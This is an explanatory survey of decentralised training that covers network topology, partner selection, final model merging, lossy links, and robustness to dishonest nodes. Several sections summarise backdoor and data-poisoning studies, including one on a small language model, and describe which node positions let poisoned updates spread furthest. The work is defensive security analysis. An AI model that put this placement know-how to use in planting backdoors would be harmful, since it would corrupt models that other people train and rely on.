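Choosing partners at random works almost as well and needs no fixed schedule. Suppose the nodes form random pairs in each round, and each pair averages its two models. With 16 nodes, each round leaves 47% of the average squared distance from the mean. It would leave 50% if the partners' values were unrelated, but a node above the mean is slightly more likely to be paired with one below it.

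This rate barely depends on the size of the network. On a fixed ring, the same long wave fades most slowly in every round, but if partners change at random, a pattern that survives one round is likely to break up in the next.

| Design | Models each node sends per round | Rounds to 1%, 16 nodes | Rounds to 1%, 64 nodes | Noise factor, 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 89 | about 1,430 | 1.5 |
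| Exponential graph | 4 (6 for 64 nodes) | 10 | 14 | 0.18 |
| One-peer exponential | 1 | 4 (exact) | 6 (exact) | 0.69 |
| Random pairs | 1 | 13 | 13 | 0.82 |

The values for random pairs are typical (root-mean-square) values. Random pairs also have about half the ring's noise factor (the disagreement caused by gradient noise), even though each node sends half as many models as in the ring.

Epidemic Learning, which de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to training. Each node sends its model to a few random others in every round. In one version, a coordinator draws the links so that all nodes have the same number of links, as in the test by Dhasade and colleagues. In the other, each node picks its recipients independently, so some nodes receive more models than others and some receive none. If each of 16 nodes picks one recipient, a given node receives nothing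 in about 36% of rounds. If each picks four, this falls to about 1%.

*HEAL* (2026) describes random networks with a fixed number of neighbours as highly robust to failures but slow to converge. They are slow compared with a server star, which computes the exact mean in every round, but not compared with a ring. A more practical problem is that any two nodes must be able to find and contact each other, which fixed links between hospitals or sensors may not allow.

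### Choosing partners by their data

Nodes might do even better by choosing partners deliberately. Yuan, Shi and colleagues studied this with *SONAR*, a benchmark for decentralised training that they presented at the MLSys conference in May 2026. They report that rings and tori can match or beat dense networks in accuracy under some conditions, with much less communication. They also find that topology matters more in larger networks and when nodes hold different data. According to another abstract of *SONAR*, no network statistic consistently predicted performance. When rounds or bandwidth were limited, types of network differed by up to about 20%.

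Changing partners at random did better than a fixed ring or torus. The benchmark's appendix, *Benchmarking topology and collaboration in Decentralized Machine Learning*, scores each method by the area under its curve of test accuracy over the rounds, so fast learning and high accuracy both raise the score. With one partner per round, random partners scored 54.9, the torus 50.2, the ring 47.8 and nodes training alone 44.5. Using two or three partners changed these scores little. The standard deviations were between five and seven, so the difference between the ring and the torus is not reliable. The comparison does not include a fully connected network, so it does not test whether a ring can beat one.

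The benchmark also compares random partners with partners from the same domain, meaning the same kind of source. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, each hospital is a domain. MIT Media Lab's *SONAR* project page gives scores for 30 nodes over 200 rounds. Dividing them by 200 gives the average accuracy during training:

| Hospitals in the network | Partners from the same hospital | Random partners |
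|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% |

Random partners did worse as the data became more varied. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and clip art of the same objects, the advantage of same-domain partners also grew from 6.4 to 8.3 points of area as the network grew from 12 to 45 nodes. The results were less clear for handwritten and printed digits from five sources, where random partners scored higher than same-source partners with 12 nodes but lower with 45. In a run with 39 nodes, random partners started behind but reached 87% accuracy after 100 rounds, compared with 83% for same-source partners.

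This seems to contradict D-Cliques, which links nodes with different data, because the two have different goals. D-Cliques aims at one model for all nodes and balances class proportions. In the hospital test, each node needs a model that works on its own hospital's images, so mixing in models from other hospitals can make it worse.

Nodes usually have no information about which others share their domain, so several methods have each node select the nodes whose models are most similar to its own. Yuan and colleagues found that this can cause what they call collaborator collapse. Two nodes with similar models average them, which makes the models even more similar, so the two select each other again in the next round. The network breaks up into small groups that fit their own few examples too closely and miss what other nodes have learned. Sometimes the two nodes come from different domains,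 which is worse because their combined data then represent neither domain well.

A partial remedy is for each node to rank the others by similarity and pick a partner at random from the top K. If K is too small, the groups still collapse and do worse than with random partners, and if K is too large, nodes mix with other domains. The best K depends on how reliable the similarity measure is. It was 3 with a noisy measure, because the noise already varied the choice of partner, and 12 with an accurate one, which was the number of other nodes in the same domain.

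Morph, another method for nodes that hold different data, does the opposite by having each node look for partners whose models differ from its own. According to the project page *Crash-recovery during decentralized training of an LLM*, Morph was more accurate than fixed topologies and epidemic methods on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and needed fewer communication rounds.

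### One global average at the end

Sparse communication may do less damage than the accuracy of the individual nodes suggests. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the nodes communicate rarely during training, then averaged all the nodes' models once at the end.

In the main experiment, 32 nodes learned to classify Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Each node had 4,096 images, mostly from a few classes. Training ran for 300 rounds of 100 gradient steps each. In each round, a node had a 20% chance of contacting one random partner, or about 60 exchanges per node over the run.

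Before the final averaging, the nodes' models performed about as poorly across all classes as models from nodes that had never communicated. Averaging them once raised accuracy sharply, close to the level of federated learning. This worked both for ResNet-18, an image network trained from random parameters, and for CLIP ViT-B/32, which had already been trained on captioned images.

According to Zhu and colleagues' communication formula, 16 nodes that run a ring all-reduce in each of 300 rounds send the equivalent of about 9,600 models. If they exchange models only rarely and run one all-reduce at the end, they send about 990, roughly a tenth as many. The final step can also be done without a global operation, since a single round of averaging with neighbours on an exponential graph improved accuracy substantially.

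The rare exchanges during training are essential. When the nodes trained without any communication, the average of their models had almost no accuracy, as usually happens when networks start from different random parameters. With rare exchanges, the average was better than the individual models throughout training.

The average of several models can be good even when each model is poor. In the earlier example with best values of +1 and −1, the nodes' values stayed away from the correct value of 0, but their mean was exactly 0. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they mapped the loss of 16 trained models and of mixtures of them. The individual models lay on a ring of high loss around a central region of low loss, and their average fell inside that region.

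They also prove that the average model can improve as quickly as it would if all nodes averaged their models exactly after every step. In their proof, part of the disagreement between nodes helps, whereas earlier proofs treat all of it as harmful. It helps because gradients computed at points scattered around the average model also contain information about how the loss curves there. The benefit grows with the square of the disagreement and the harm with its cube, so disagreement can help only if it isn't too large.

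The proof requires a learning rate between 1/L and 2/L, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. In this range, steps on a simple bowl-shaped loss overshoot the minimum but still get closer to it. The proof also assumes that the loss curves more sharply in every direction as training reduces it. Researchers often observe such sharpening, but this version of the assumption is strong.

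As training progresses and the gradient shrinks, the proof allows less disagreement between nodes, which suggests that they should communicate most towards the end. To test this, Zhu and colleagues let 16 nodes average globally during only a tenth or a twentieth of the rounds. The later this period came, the higher the final accuracy. *A Single Merging Suffices* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy rises steeply when global averaging starts and soon drops again when it stops, which is why early averaging is less useful. Kong and colleagues found in 2021 that close agreement early in training helps modestly when nodes have similar data.

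The earlier version stated that one merge was enough to match training with a central server. The 2026 version claims only a large improvement, with results close to those of federated learning. All the experiments used image classification, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for language models.

### Unreliable links

Most of these results assume that every message arrives complete. *Operating Regimes of Decentralized Learning Under Mobility and Bandwidth Constraints* (Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails in wireless networks, where links form and break as devices move.

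Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, simulated 20 nodes that split their models into small packets and did not retransmit lost ones. Under these conditions, a node that discards incomplete models learns nothing from others. The model for CIFAR-10 takes about 1,700 packets, so with 10% loss a complete copy almost never arrives.

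When packets are lost, a node can fill the gaps in a neighbour's model with its own parameters. A model that arrives 90% complete then moves the receiver's model only 90% as far, on average, as a complete one would, so data from nodes with poor links has less influence. To correct this, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's method, DFL-AA, divides each neighbour's weight by the share of its packets that usually arrives. It also gives older models less weight, because the nodes run asynchronously.

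The next table shows test accuracy with 10% loss and data that differed strongly between nodes. The researchers adapted AD-PSGD and SWIFT, two older methods for nodes that work at different speeds, to fill gaps in the same way. The random network had an average of four neighbours per node.

| Data and method | Ring | Random network | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters), DFL-AA | 68.2% | 74.9% | 81.6% |
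| EMNIST, SWIFT | 68.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| EMNIST, AD-PSGD | 68.6% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DFL-AA | 41.6% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SWIFT | 41.4% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AD-PSGD | 41.0% | 38.9% | 37.7% |

Whether extra links help depends on how nodes combine the models they receive. Extra links raised accuracy with DFL-AA, by 13 percentage points on EMNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it with AD-PSGD on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because AD-PSGD, in its original form, averages with one random neighbour at a time, so having more neighbours does not give a node more models to average at each step.

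Packet loss did little harm when the method corrected for it. On the random network, raising packet loss from 10% to 50% lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one percentage point for DFL-AA and 4.5 points for SWIFT.

However, the simulation assumes always enough bandwidth. Each node in the fully connected network sends its model to 19 others but takes no longer than a node on the ring. On a real wireless channel that the nodes share, these extra messages would take time and could cause more of them to be lost. The results therefore show how much density can add to accuracy when bandwidth is not limited.

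### Large clusters and language models

Experiments with a few dozen nodes can make sparse networks look better than they are at scale. The DBench study (2025) compared centralised and decentralised training on large clusters and found that accuracy rose with the number of connections and was very sensitive to differences between the nodes' copies of the model. Based on these findings, the study introduced Ada, a method that changes the communication graph during training and reached accuracy comparable to centralised training even with 1,008 graphics processors.

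Topology makes little difference when small groups of nodes train language models. *SUDA-Muon* (2026) adapts Muon, a popular optimiser for language models, to decentralised training and tests it with GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. *ReasFlow* (2026), which reports the same experiments, gives the four-node results as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Perplexity was 15.75 on the fully connected network, 15.74 on the ring and 15.73 on a line. With 8 and 12 nodes, the fully connected network did best, again by a small margin. The nodes held similar data, and rings this small do not mix very slowly.

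Over the internet, waiting is often a larger problem than the amount of data sent. DiLoCo's all-reduce, for example, makes every site wait for the slowest. NoLoCo, which Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces this step with gossip. Each site partly averages its model with that of one random partner, so it waits only for that partner. A modified momentum step keeps the copies from drifting apart. The researchers tested NoLoCo on models with 125 million to 6.8 billion parameters. They estimate that its averaging step is about ten times faster than DiLoCo's all-reduce for a few hundred machines connected over the internet.

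Some systems for distant sites speed up communication other than model averaging. GWTF, which the project page *Crash-recovery during decentralized training of an LLM* also describes, chooses better routes for small batches of data through machines that may join or fail at any time. This cuts training time for GPT- and LLaMA-like models by up to 45% in difficult conditions, but that gain is not evidence about how densely nodes should link when they average their models.

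## How far does one dishonest node's influence reach?

With plain averaging, a dishonest node can influence every other node in a connected network, however many links away. Honest nodes average whatever models they receive, so corruption spreads along the same links as knowledge. For example, Sakarvadia and colleagues traced the spread of rare knowledge using images marked with a red square, and security researchers use the same kind of image to plant hidden faults in a model. Topology determines how quickly the influence arrives, how strong it is and which nodes it affects most.

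### One node that always reports 1

Suppose each node in a 16-node network holds one number. One dishonest node reports 1 in every round and ignores everything it receives. The other 15 start at 0, and each replaces its value with the equally weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. No node trains, so only averaging changes the values.

In the fully connected network, every honest node averages fifteen zeros and a one, which gives 1/16. On the ring, only the dishonest node's two neighbours change in the first round, and they move to 1/3. The node directly opposite the dishonest one stays at 0 until round 8, when it reaches about 0.0003.

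On the star, the result depends on whether the dishonest node is the hub or an outer node. If it is the hub, each outer node averages its own 0 with the hub's 1 and moves to 1/2 in the first round. If it is an outer node, the hub moves to 1/16 in the first round while the other outer nodes stay at 0, and those nodes reach only 1/32 in the second.

In the long run, all honest nodes approach 1 on every connected network. The influence weights calculated earlier don't apply here because they assume that every node averages. A node that never changes its value eventually has all the influence, and topology affects only how long this takes. After the early rounds, the honest nodes' distance from 1 shrinks by a nearly constant factor per round, so it halves at regular intervals. The figures in the next table follow directly from the averaging rule.

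| Dishonest node | Honest nodes' mean after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Rounds to halve the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any node, fully connected | 0.063 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 11 |
| Any node, ring | 0.044 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 54 |
| Outer node, star | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 31 |
| Hub, star | 0.500 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1 |

Corruption spreads about five times as fast in the fully connected network as on the ring. But the number of links alone does not determine the speed, because the star has fewer links than the ring and its hub is by far the most dangerous position in the table for a dishonest node.

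Metropolis–Hastings weights would reduce the hub's power, because each outer node would give the hub only 1/16 of its total weight, provided it knew the hub's true degree. The remaining distance would then take 11 rounds to halve if the hub were dishonest, as in the fully connected network, and 176 rounds if an outer node were.

### How local training pulls the models back

Honest nodes normally train on their own data between averaging rounds, which can pull their models away from the corruption. Suppose 0 is the best value for every honest node's data and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the earlier example with different data. Each gradient step then removes a tenth of a node's distance from 0. The honest nodes no longer drift all the way to 1, but settle at values where training lowers them as much as averaging raises them.

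In the fully connected network, the honest nodes all settle at 0.40. On the ring, they settle at 0.19 on average, with the dishonest node's two neighbours at 0.63 and the node opposite it at 0.02. Only those two neighbours do worse than they would in the fully connected network. On the star, the honest nodes settle at 0.17 on average if an outer node is dishonest and at 0.91 if the hub is.

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use an epidemic model to describe this balance for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever the input carries a certain mark. The model otherwise works normally, so its ordinary accuracy does not reveal the fault. In the epidemic analogy, honest nodes are the people who can catch the disease, corrupted updates are the infection, and local training is the recovery.

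Each node i has a level of corruption sᵢ. In every round, three things happen to it:

1. Averaging replaces it with the weighted average of the levels on the node and its neighbours.
2. On honest nodes, local training removes a share δ of what is left.
3. Dishonest nodes add a fixed amount u to their own level.

For an honest node, this gives:

**sᵢ(new) = (1 − δ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · sⱼ**

A dishonest node has a δ of 0 and adds u. With one dishonest node, Pan and Tang derive an upper limit on the level at an honest node D links away, which approaches u·(1 − δ)ᴰ/δ after many rounds. If training removes 30% per round, each additional link lowers the limit by 30%. On the 16-node ring, the limit is 2.3u for a neighbour of the dishonest node and 0.19u for the opposite node. Actual levels are lower because the limit includes the decay along the path but not the dilution from averaging.

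In this model, if the weights are doubly stochastic, averaging moves corruption between nodes without changing the total. The total on the honest nodes therefore settles at the level where training removes as much per round as the dishonest node adds. This level is u·(1 − δ)/δ on every connected network, or 2.3u if δ is 0.3. Topology affects only how this total is divided among the honest nodes. In the fully connected network, each of the 15 honest nodes holds 0.16u. On the ring, the dishonest node's two neighbours hold 0.77u each, and the node opposite it holds less than 0.001u.

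This differs from the example above, where the honest nodes' values added up to 6.0 in the fully connected network and 2.9 on the ring, because the dishonest node in that example always reports 1. Pan and Tang's dishonest node instead adds a fixed amount to its own model, which it also averages with its neighbours' models. On the ring it has only two links and passes corruption on slowly, so its own level rises further before the outflow matches what it adds, reaching 2.3u compared with 1.2u in the fully connected network. Sparse links therefore reduce the total damage only if something limits the size of what the dishonest node sends.

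Pan and Tang tested the model on 20 nodes over 15 rounds of training with plain averaging. They assumed a decay of 30% and compared each node's predicted level with how often the backdoor worked on it. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.49 for a small language model that classified sentences from medical abstracts and 0.68 for a network that recognised traffic signs. If ties are ignored, the predictions put about 75% of node pairs in the right order for the language model and about 84% for the traffic-sign network.

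The model therefore roughly predicts which nodes corruption affects most, but not how badly they will fail. In the language model, the backdoor's success rose smoothly with the strength of the corrupted updates, whereas in the traffic-sign network it jumped from low to high over a narrow range. With such a threshold, spreading the same total corruption across more nodes can keep all of them below it, or push all of them above it if the total is large.

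### Which positions do the most harm

With a server star or a fully connected network and equal weights, it doesn't matter which node is dishonest, because every model reaches all the others in one round. In other networks, the dishonest node's position can matter a great deal.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, made three of 60 nodes (5%) dishonest. These nodes trained on marked images and amplified their updates. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on ordinary images, the backdoor worked about twice as often when the dishonest nodes were well connected as when they were placed at random. Once accuracy had reached 97%, the backdoor worked almost every time wherever the dishonest nodes were, so a good position mainly made it succeed sooner. Dishonest nodes chosen with knowledge of only a fifth of the network still reached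 98% success in the end, instead of 99%.

When Syros and colleagues let random links fail, nodes missed some of their neighbours' updates, and the backdoor was usually more successful during the earlier part of training. Most of the lost updates came from honest nodes and would have diluted the corruption.

They also compared three types of network and found the scale-free one most vulnerable, which they attribute to its hubs. But the scale-free network had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network (in which some links connect distant parts) and 166 in the random network. Its higher density may have contributed to its vulnerability.

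A dishonest node does not always do the most damage at a hub. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) compared central, random and widely spaced positions for five dishonest nodes in networks of 25. The dishonest nodes trained on distorted clothing images and ignored their neighbours' models, while the honest nodes used gradient tracking. The table below shows the honest nodes' final accuracy when nodes held similar data, averaged over 20 networks of each type. Random guessing would give 10%.

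| Network | Central positions | Random positions | Widely spaced positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (links only between nearby nodes) | 34.3% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| Sparse network with hubs | 19.3% | 21.1% | about 20% |

In the geometric network, dishonest nodes did the least harm when they held central positions. The most central nodes there tend to lie close together, so they influence largely the same neighbours and leave distant nodes unaffected. In the sparse network with hubs, dishonest nodes did slightly more harm in central positions than elsewhere. Position made little difference in random networks, where most nodes have similar degrees and short paths to one another. The differences between positions also narrowed when the nodes held different data.

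Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, combine closeness and overlap in one measure. For a group of dishonest nodes, the measure adds up the weight with which their models reach the honest nodes, directly or through others, in every round of training, then divides by the number of honest nodes. It depends on the mixing matrix and the number of rounds, but not on the data.

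For a single dishonest node in the 16-node networks, with Metropolis–Hastings weights and 30 rounds, this exposure comes to:

- 1.88 for any node of the fully connected network;
- 1.88 for the hub of the star;
- 1.70 for any node of the ring;
- 1.08 for an outer node of the star.

The ring and the fully connected network have similar scores because the measure adds up the corruption over all honest nodes, and on the ring the corruption is concentrated near the dishonest node. By this measure, the hub is no more dangerous than a node of the fully connected network, but it is much more dangerous than an outer node.

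Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the measure with 50 nodes, five of them dishonest, on MNIST with similar data and the same weighting rule. The networks all had about four or five links per node, so density cannot explain much of the difference between them. The dishonest nodes marked and relabelled a fifth of their images but otherwise trained like the honest nodes. The next table shows how often the backdoor worked on the honest nodes after 30 rounds, averaged over five runs.

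| Network | Random positions | Highest degree | Widely spaced | Chosen for high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Dense core with sparse surroundings | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Small, fully linked groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |

A node's degree predicted harm well in the two networks with pronounced hubs, but no better than chance in the other two. In the network of equal groups, all placements of the dishonest nodes gave fairly similar results. The study supports the explanation that harm depends on how much of the honest network the dishonest nodes reach together, and that hubs are dangerous only where they provide that reach.

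The positions of the dishonest nodes also affect how reliable a security test is. If those nodes happen to be remote, the method looks safer than it is. In the scale-free network, a test with randomly placed nodes would have shown the backdoor to be only a third as successful as it was with the same number of nodes placed elsewhere.

### When averaging withstands bad data

By contrast, Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, found that plain averaging coped well with bad data, even when the best-connected node held it. They trained 50 nodes on MNIST in a scale-free network so sparse that it had no loops. They altered some images labelled 9 to look like 4s. This mainly makes the model worse at recognising 4s, because it learns to label 4-like shapes as 9s.

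In the most severe test, 90% of the nines were bad. These bad nines were either spread over the 45 best-connected nodes or all on the largest hub. The next table gives the F1 score for the digit 4, which combines the share of fours that a model finds with the share of its "four" answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Location of the bad images | Decentralised network | Server star |
|---|---|---|
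| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One node (the hub in the decentralised network) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 45 nodes | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A single machine trained on all the images, good and bad, scored 0.84. Decentralised training therefore did better than pooling the data when the bad images were all on one node, and worse when they were spread across 45 nodes. In a pooled dataset, each bad image counts as much as a good one, whereas thousands of bad images on a single node affect only one of the 50 models that enter the averages.

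The result is somewhat stronger than it looks, because nodes weighted each model by the size of its dataset. When the hub held all the bad nines, it had nearly six times as many images as any other node, and so more influence than its links alone would give it. Even so, in the tests with bad data on many nodes, overall accuracy in the decentralised network never fell by more than about ten percentage points, because the other eight digits were hardly affected.

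Sabella and colleagues conclude that bad data do less harm on one node than on many, regardless of how central that node is. But their experiment mostly shows that bad data do less harm on one node than on 45. The single node was always the best-connected one, and without a test on a peripheral node, the experiment cannot show how much position mattered.

They also found that nodes with at least one neighbour free of bad data recognised fours better than the network average. They suggest that denser networks may therefore cope better when only some nodes have bad data, because more nodes would have such a neighbour. They did not vary the density to test this.

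### Do crafted models explain the difference?

A dishonest node's position can matter even if the node does not send a crafted model. In the backdoor test by Gabrielli and Tolomei, the dishonest nodes changed only their data, and their position still made a threefold difference in some networks. The nodes in Sabella and colleagues' experiment had bad data but followed the rules, while those of Syros and colleagues deliberately amplified their updates. This difference alone does not determine whether position matters.

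Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, obtained a similar result with 150 nodes, 45 of which had marked and mislabelled some of their images but otherwise followed the protocol. In a network with a few large hubs, giving these 45 nodes the best-connected positions instead of random ones raised the backdoor's success rate by 48 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 38 points. In a small-world network, where nodes have more equal numbers of connections, the differences were only one point for backdoor success and six for accuracy.

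Position may matter more for bad data than for crafted models. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested nodes that shifted their models by a large fixed amount before sending them. In the six networks they studied, this lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the nodes were placed at random and by about 21 when they were in the most exposed positions. The relative difference was much smaller than in the backdoor test, although accuracy and backdoor success are not directly comparable.

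The 16-node example shows the same pattern. Here the best value is 1 for one node's data and 0 for everyone else's, the learning rate is 0.1, and nodes average with equal weights. The next table shows where the mean of the other 15 nodes settles when that node follows the rules and when it always reports 1.

| Position of the bad node | Follows the rules with bad data | Always reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
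| Any node, fully connected | 0.063 | 0.40 |
| Any node, ring | 0.054 | 0.19 |
| Outer node, star | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Hub, star | 0.36 | 0.91 |

A dishonest node is 2.5 to 6.4 times as harmful, depending on its position, if it sends a fixed report instead of averaging its model with its neighbours' models. A node with bad data that still averages does less harm because its neighbours correct its model before it sends the next one. However, position matters more for bad data, which becomes about ten times as harmful when the node moves from the edge of the star to the hub, compared with about five times for a fixed report.

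Two other differences explain the conflict better. One is whether the honest nodes' data contradict the fault. In Sabella and colleagues' experiment, every node had correctly labelled fours, so each round of local training worked directly against the error. In a backdoor test, honest nodes have no images with the mark. Their training weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the model, so the fault can survive long enough to spread.

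The other difference is the number of bad nodes. Pham and colleagues found that five bad nodes out of 150 had almost no effect in the network with large hubs, even when the bad nodes were the hubs. This test was more favourable to the honest nodes, because each node was online only 20% of the time and sent its model in eight parts. The result still agrees with the finding that a single hub with bad data does little damage. Position mattered when there were more bad nodes. Under the same conditions, 20 bad nodes at the best-connected positions did almost as much harm as 40 at random positions.

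An attacker who sends crafted models needs fewer nodes. Syros and colleagues used three dishonest nodes, 5% of the network, and their backdoor eventually worked almost every time. In Pham and colleagues' test, a similar share, 3%, had almost no effect. The models, data and marked images also differed, so amplification may not explain the whole difference. But plain averaging sets no limit on what a dishonest node sends, whereas a node that trains honestly on bad data can move its model only as far as its gradients allow.

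## How many dishonest nodes can a network withstand if nodes filter what they receive?

If nodes average the models they receive without filtering them, one dishonest node can influence the whole network because nothing limits what it can send. Robust aggregation limits this influence by having each honest node drop or shrink the models that differ most from the rest before averaging. With this protection, a fully connected network of 16 nodes can withstand up to five dishonest nodes in theory, and three with a practical rule. The ring and the star have no such guarantee against even one dishonest node.

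### Trimming the extremes

Suppose a node holds the value 5 and its five neighbours report 3, 4, 6, 7 and 100. The neighbour reporting 100 is dishonest. Plain averaging gives 20.8. If the node drops the lowest and highest reports and averages its own value with the remaining three, it gets (5 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 5.5. The average of the five honest values is 5, so the dishonest node still causes a small error, but the result stays between 4.5 and 5.5 whatever that node reports.

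Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, apply this rule to whole models. The operator first chooses F, the number of dishonest nodes that the method should withstand. In each round, every honest node then does the following:

1. It sends its model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. For each parameter separately, it drops the F largest and the F smallest of its neighbours' values.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, all with equal weight.
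4. It takes a gradient step, using the gradient at its old model.

A node may therefore use some parameters of a neighbour's model and drop others. F only has to be an upper limit, and the method also works when every node is honest.

The rule works only if each node has enough neighbours. To guard against one dishonest neighbour, a node drops two reports. A node on a ring receives only two, so it drops both and trains alone. Keeping one of them would not help, because when the two neighbours disagree, the node has no majority to follow. An outer node of a star receives only the hub's report, which it can either accept or ignore.

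Trimming also removes honest information, such as the report of 3 in the example. This matters most when nodes hold different data, because an unusual model may come from an honest hospital with unusual patients. Yang and Bajwa's proof assumes that nodes hold similar data and that the loss is convex. Under these assumptions, all honest nodes train toward the same model, and the model they learn approaches the best possible one as their datasets grow.

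### Which networks let honest nodes agree

In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied a gentler filter for nodes that each hold one number. A node drops at most F reports above its own value and at most F below it. On any network, this keeps the honest nodes' values within the range of their starting values, but whether the nodes also come to agree depends on the topology.

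Nodes that filter what they receive can fail to agree even if every node is honest. Suppose 16 nodes form two cliques of eight, and each node has one more link, to a partner in the other clique. One clique starts at 0 and the other at 1, and F is 1. Each node receives seven reports equal to its own value and drops the one that differs, so no node ever changes its value.

This network looks very well connected by the usual measures. It has 64 of the 120 possible links, every node has eight neighbours, and an attacker would have to remove eight nodes to split it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses this design, with cliques of any size, to show why such measures are not enough. The links between the cliques all end at different nodes, so no node receives enough information from outside its clique.

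LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that group. The network of two cliques is only 1-robust.

With this filter, honest nodes are certain to agree if and only if the network formed by the honest nodes and the links between them is (F + 1)-robust. Robustness ensures that either the group of honest nodes with the highest values or the group with the lowest has a node with at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group. The filter can drop only F of these neighbours' reports, so the node uses at least one, which moves its value towards the others. The condition is the same whether F limits the number of dishonest nodes in the whole network or only the number next to any honest node.

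An operator does not know which nodes will be dishonest, so a safe choice is a network that is (2F + 1)-robust as a whole, because removing up to F incoming links from each node lowers its robustness r by at most F. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses the same property to design communication networks for groups of language-model agents.

A fully connected network of n nodes has robustness n/2, rounded up, the highest possible for its size. If five of 16 nodes are dishonest, the 11 honest ones form a 6-robust network, the minimum the condition allows. If six are dishonest, the honest ones form a 5-robust network, but the condition requires a 7-robust one. In a ring or star, the honest nodes form at most a 1-robust network, but the condition requires a 2-robust one even with a single dishonest node.

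Yang and Bajwa instead consider the network that remains after removing all dishonest nodes and up to F incoming links from each honest node. Whichever links are removed, at least F + 1 nodes must each still be able to reach every other remaining node. For 16 fully connected nodes, the limit is again five dishonest nodes. A 16-node ring fails with one dishonest node, because removing that node leaves a line of 15. If each end node then loses its only incoming link, no node can reach both ends.

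### Building robust networks with fewer links

Robust networks do not have to be very dense. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new node joins with links to at least r existing nodes. Five fully connected nodes form a 3-robust network with ten links. Adding 11 more nodes with three links each gives a 3-robust network of 16 nodes and 43 links, about a third of the 120 links in a fully connected network of that size. This network lets honest nodes agree even if each of them has one dishonest neighbour.

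Checking whether an existing network is r-robust is much harder, since the definition covers every possible pair of groups. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast on all large networks. For networks with randomly placed links, the smallest number of neighbours any node has is a good guide to robustness. Yang and Bajwa observed that their condition often holds when every node has more than 2F neighbours. Zhang and colleagues proved that large random networks become r-robust at about the same density at which every node has at least r neighbours. For 1,000 nodes and r = 3, their formula gives an average of about 11 links per node.

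The network does not need to be robust in every round. In a simulation with 14 nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links in nine out of every ten rounds, and the honest nodes still reached agreement, but took longer.

However, agreement does not guarantee a good result. In the same simulation, the dishonest node could steer the others to any value within the range of their starting values by keeping its own value fixed there, but it could not pull them outside that range.

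When a model has many parameters, trimming each one separately keeps it within the range of the honest values, but the combination may be one that no mixture of honest models could produce. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) notes that to rule this out, nodes that repeatedly exchange and average models would need a network of at least (d + 2)·f + 1 nodes, where d is the number of parameters and f the number of dishonest nodes. This is impractical, since a model with a million parameters would need over a million nodes to withstand one dishonest node.

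### Filtering differences instead of models

Gaucher and colleagues choose a goal that does not depend on the number of parameters. After a round of communication, the honest nodes' models must be closer to the mean of the honest models than before, measured by the average squared distance. Each honest node updates its model by:

**xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + s · F(xⱼ − xᵢ, for all neighbours j)**

Here s is a step size, and F now stands for a rule that sums the differences while limiting the effect of outliers. If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip averaging. The node filters differences rather than models because robustly averaging the models gives a biased estimate of the network's mean when links are sparse and the nodes' data differ.

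In the earlier example, the differences from the node's own value of 5 are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 95. With a step size of 1/6, the plain sum moves the node to 20.8, as before. Gaucher and colleagues analyse two better rules, given here for equal link weights and up to b dishonest neighbours:

- **Trimming** drops the b longest differences. With b = 1, it drops the 95. The others add up to 0, so the node stays at 5.
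- **Clipping** shortens all longer differences to the length of the 2b-th longest. The second-longest difference has length 2, so 95 becomes 2. The sum is 2, and the node moves to 5.33.

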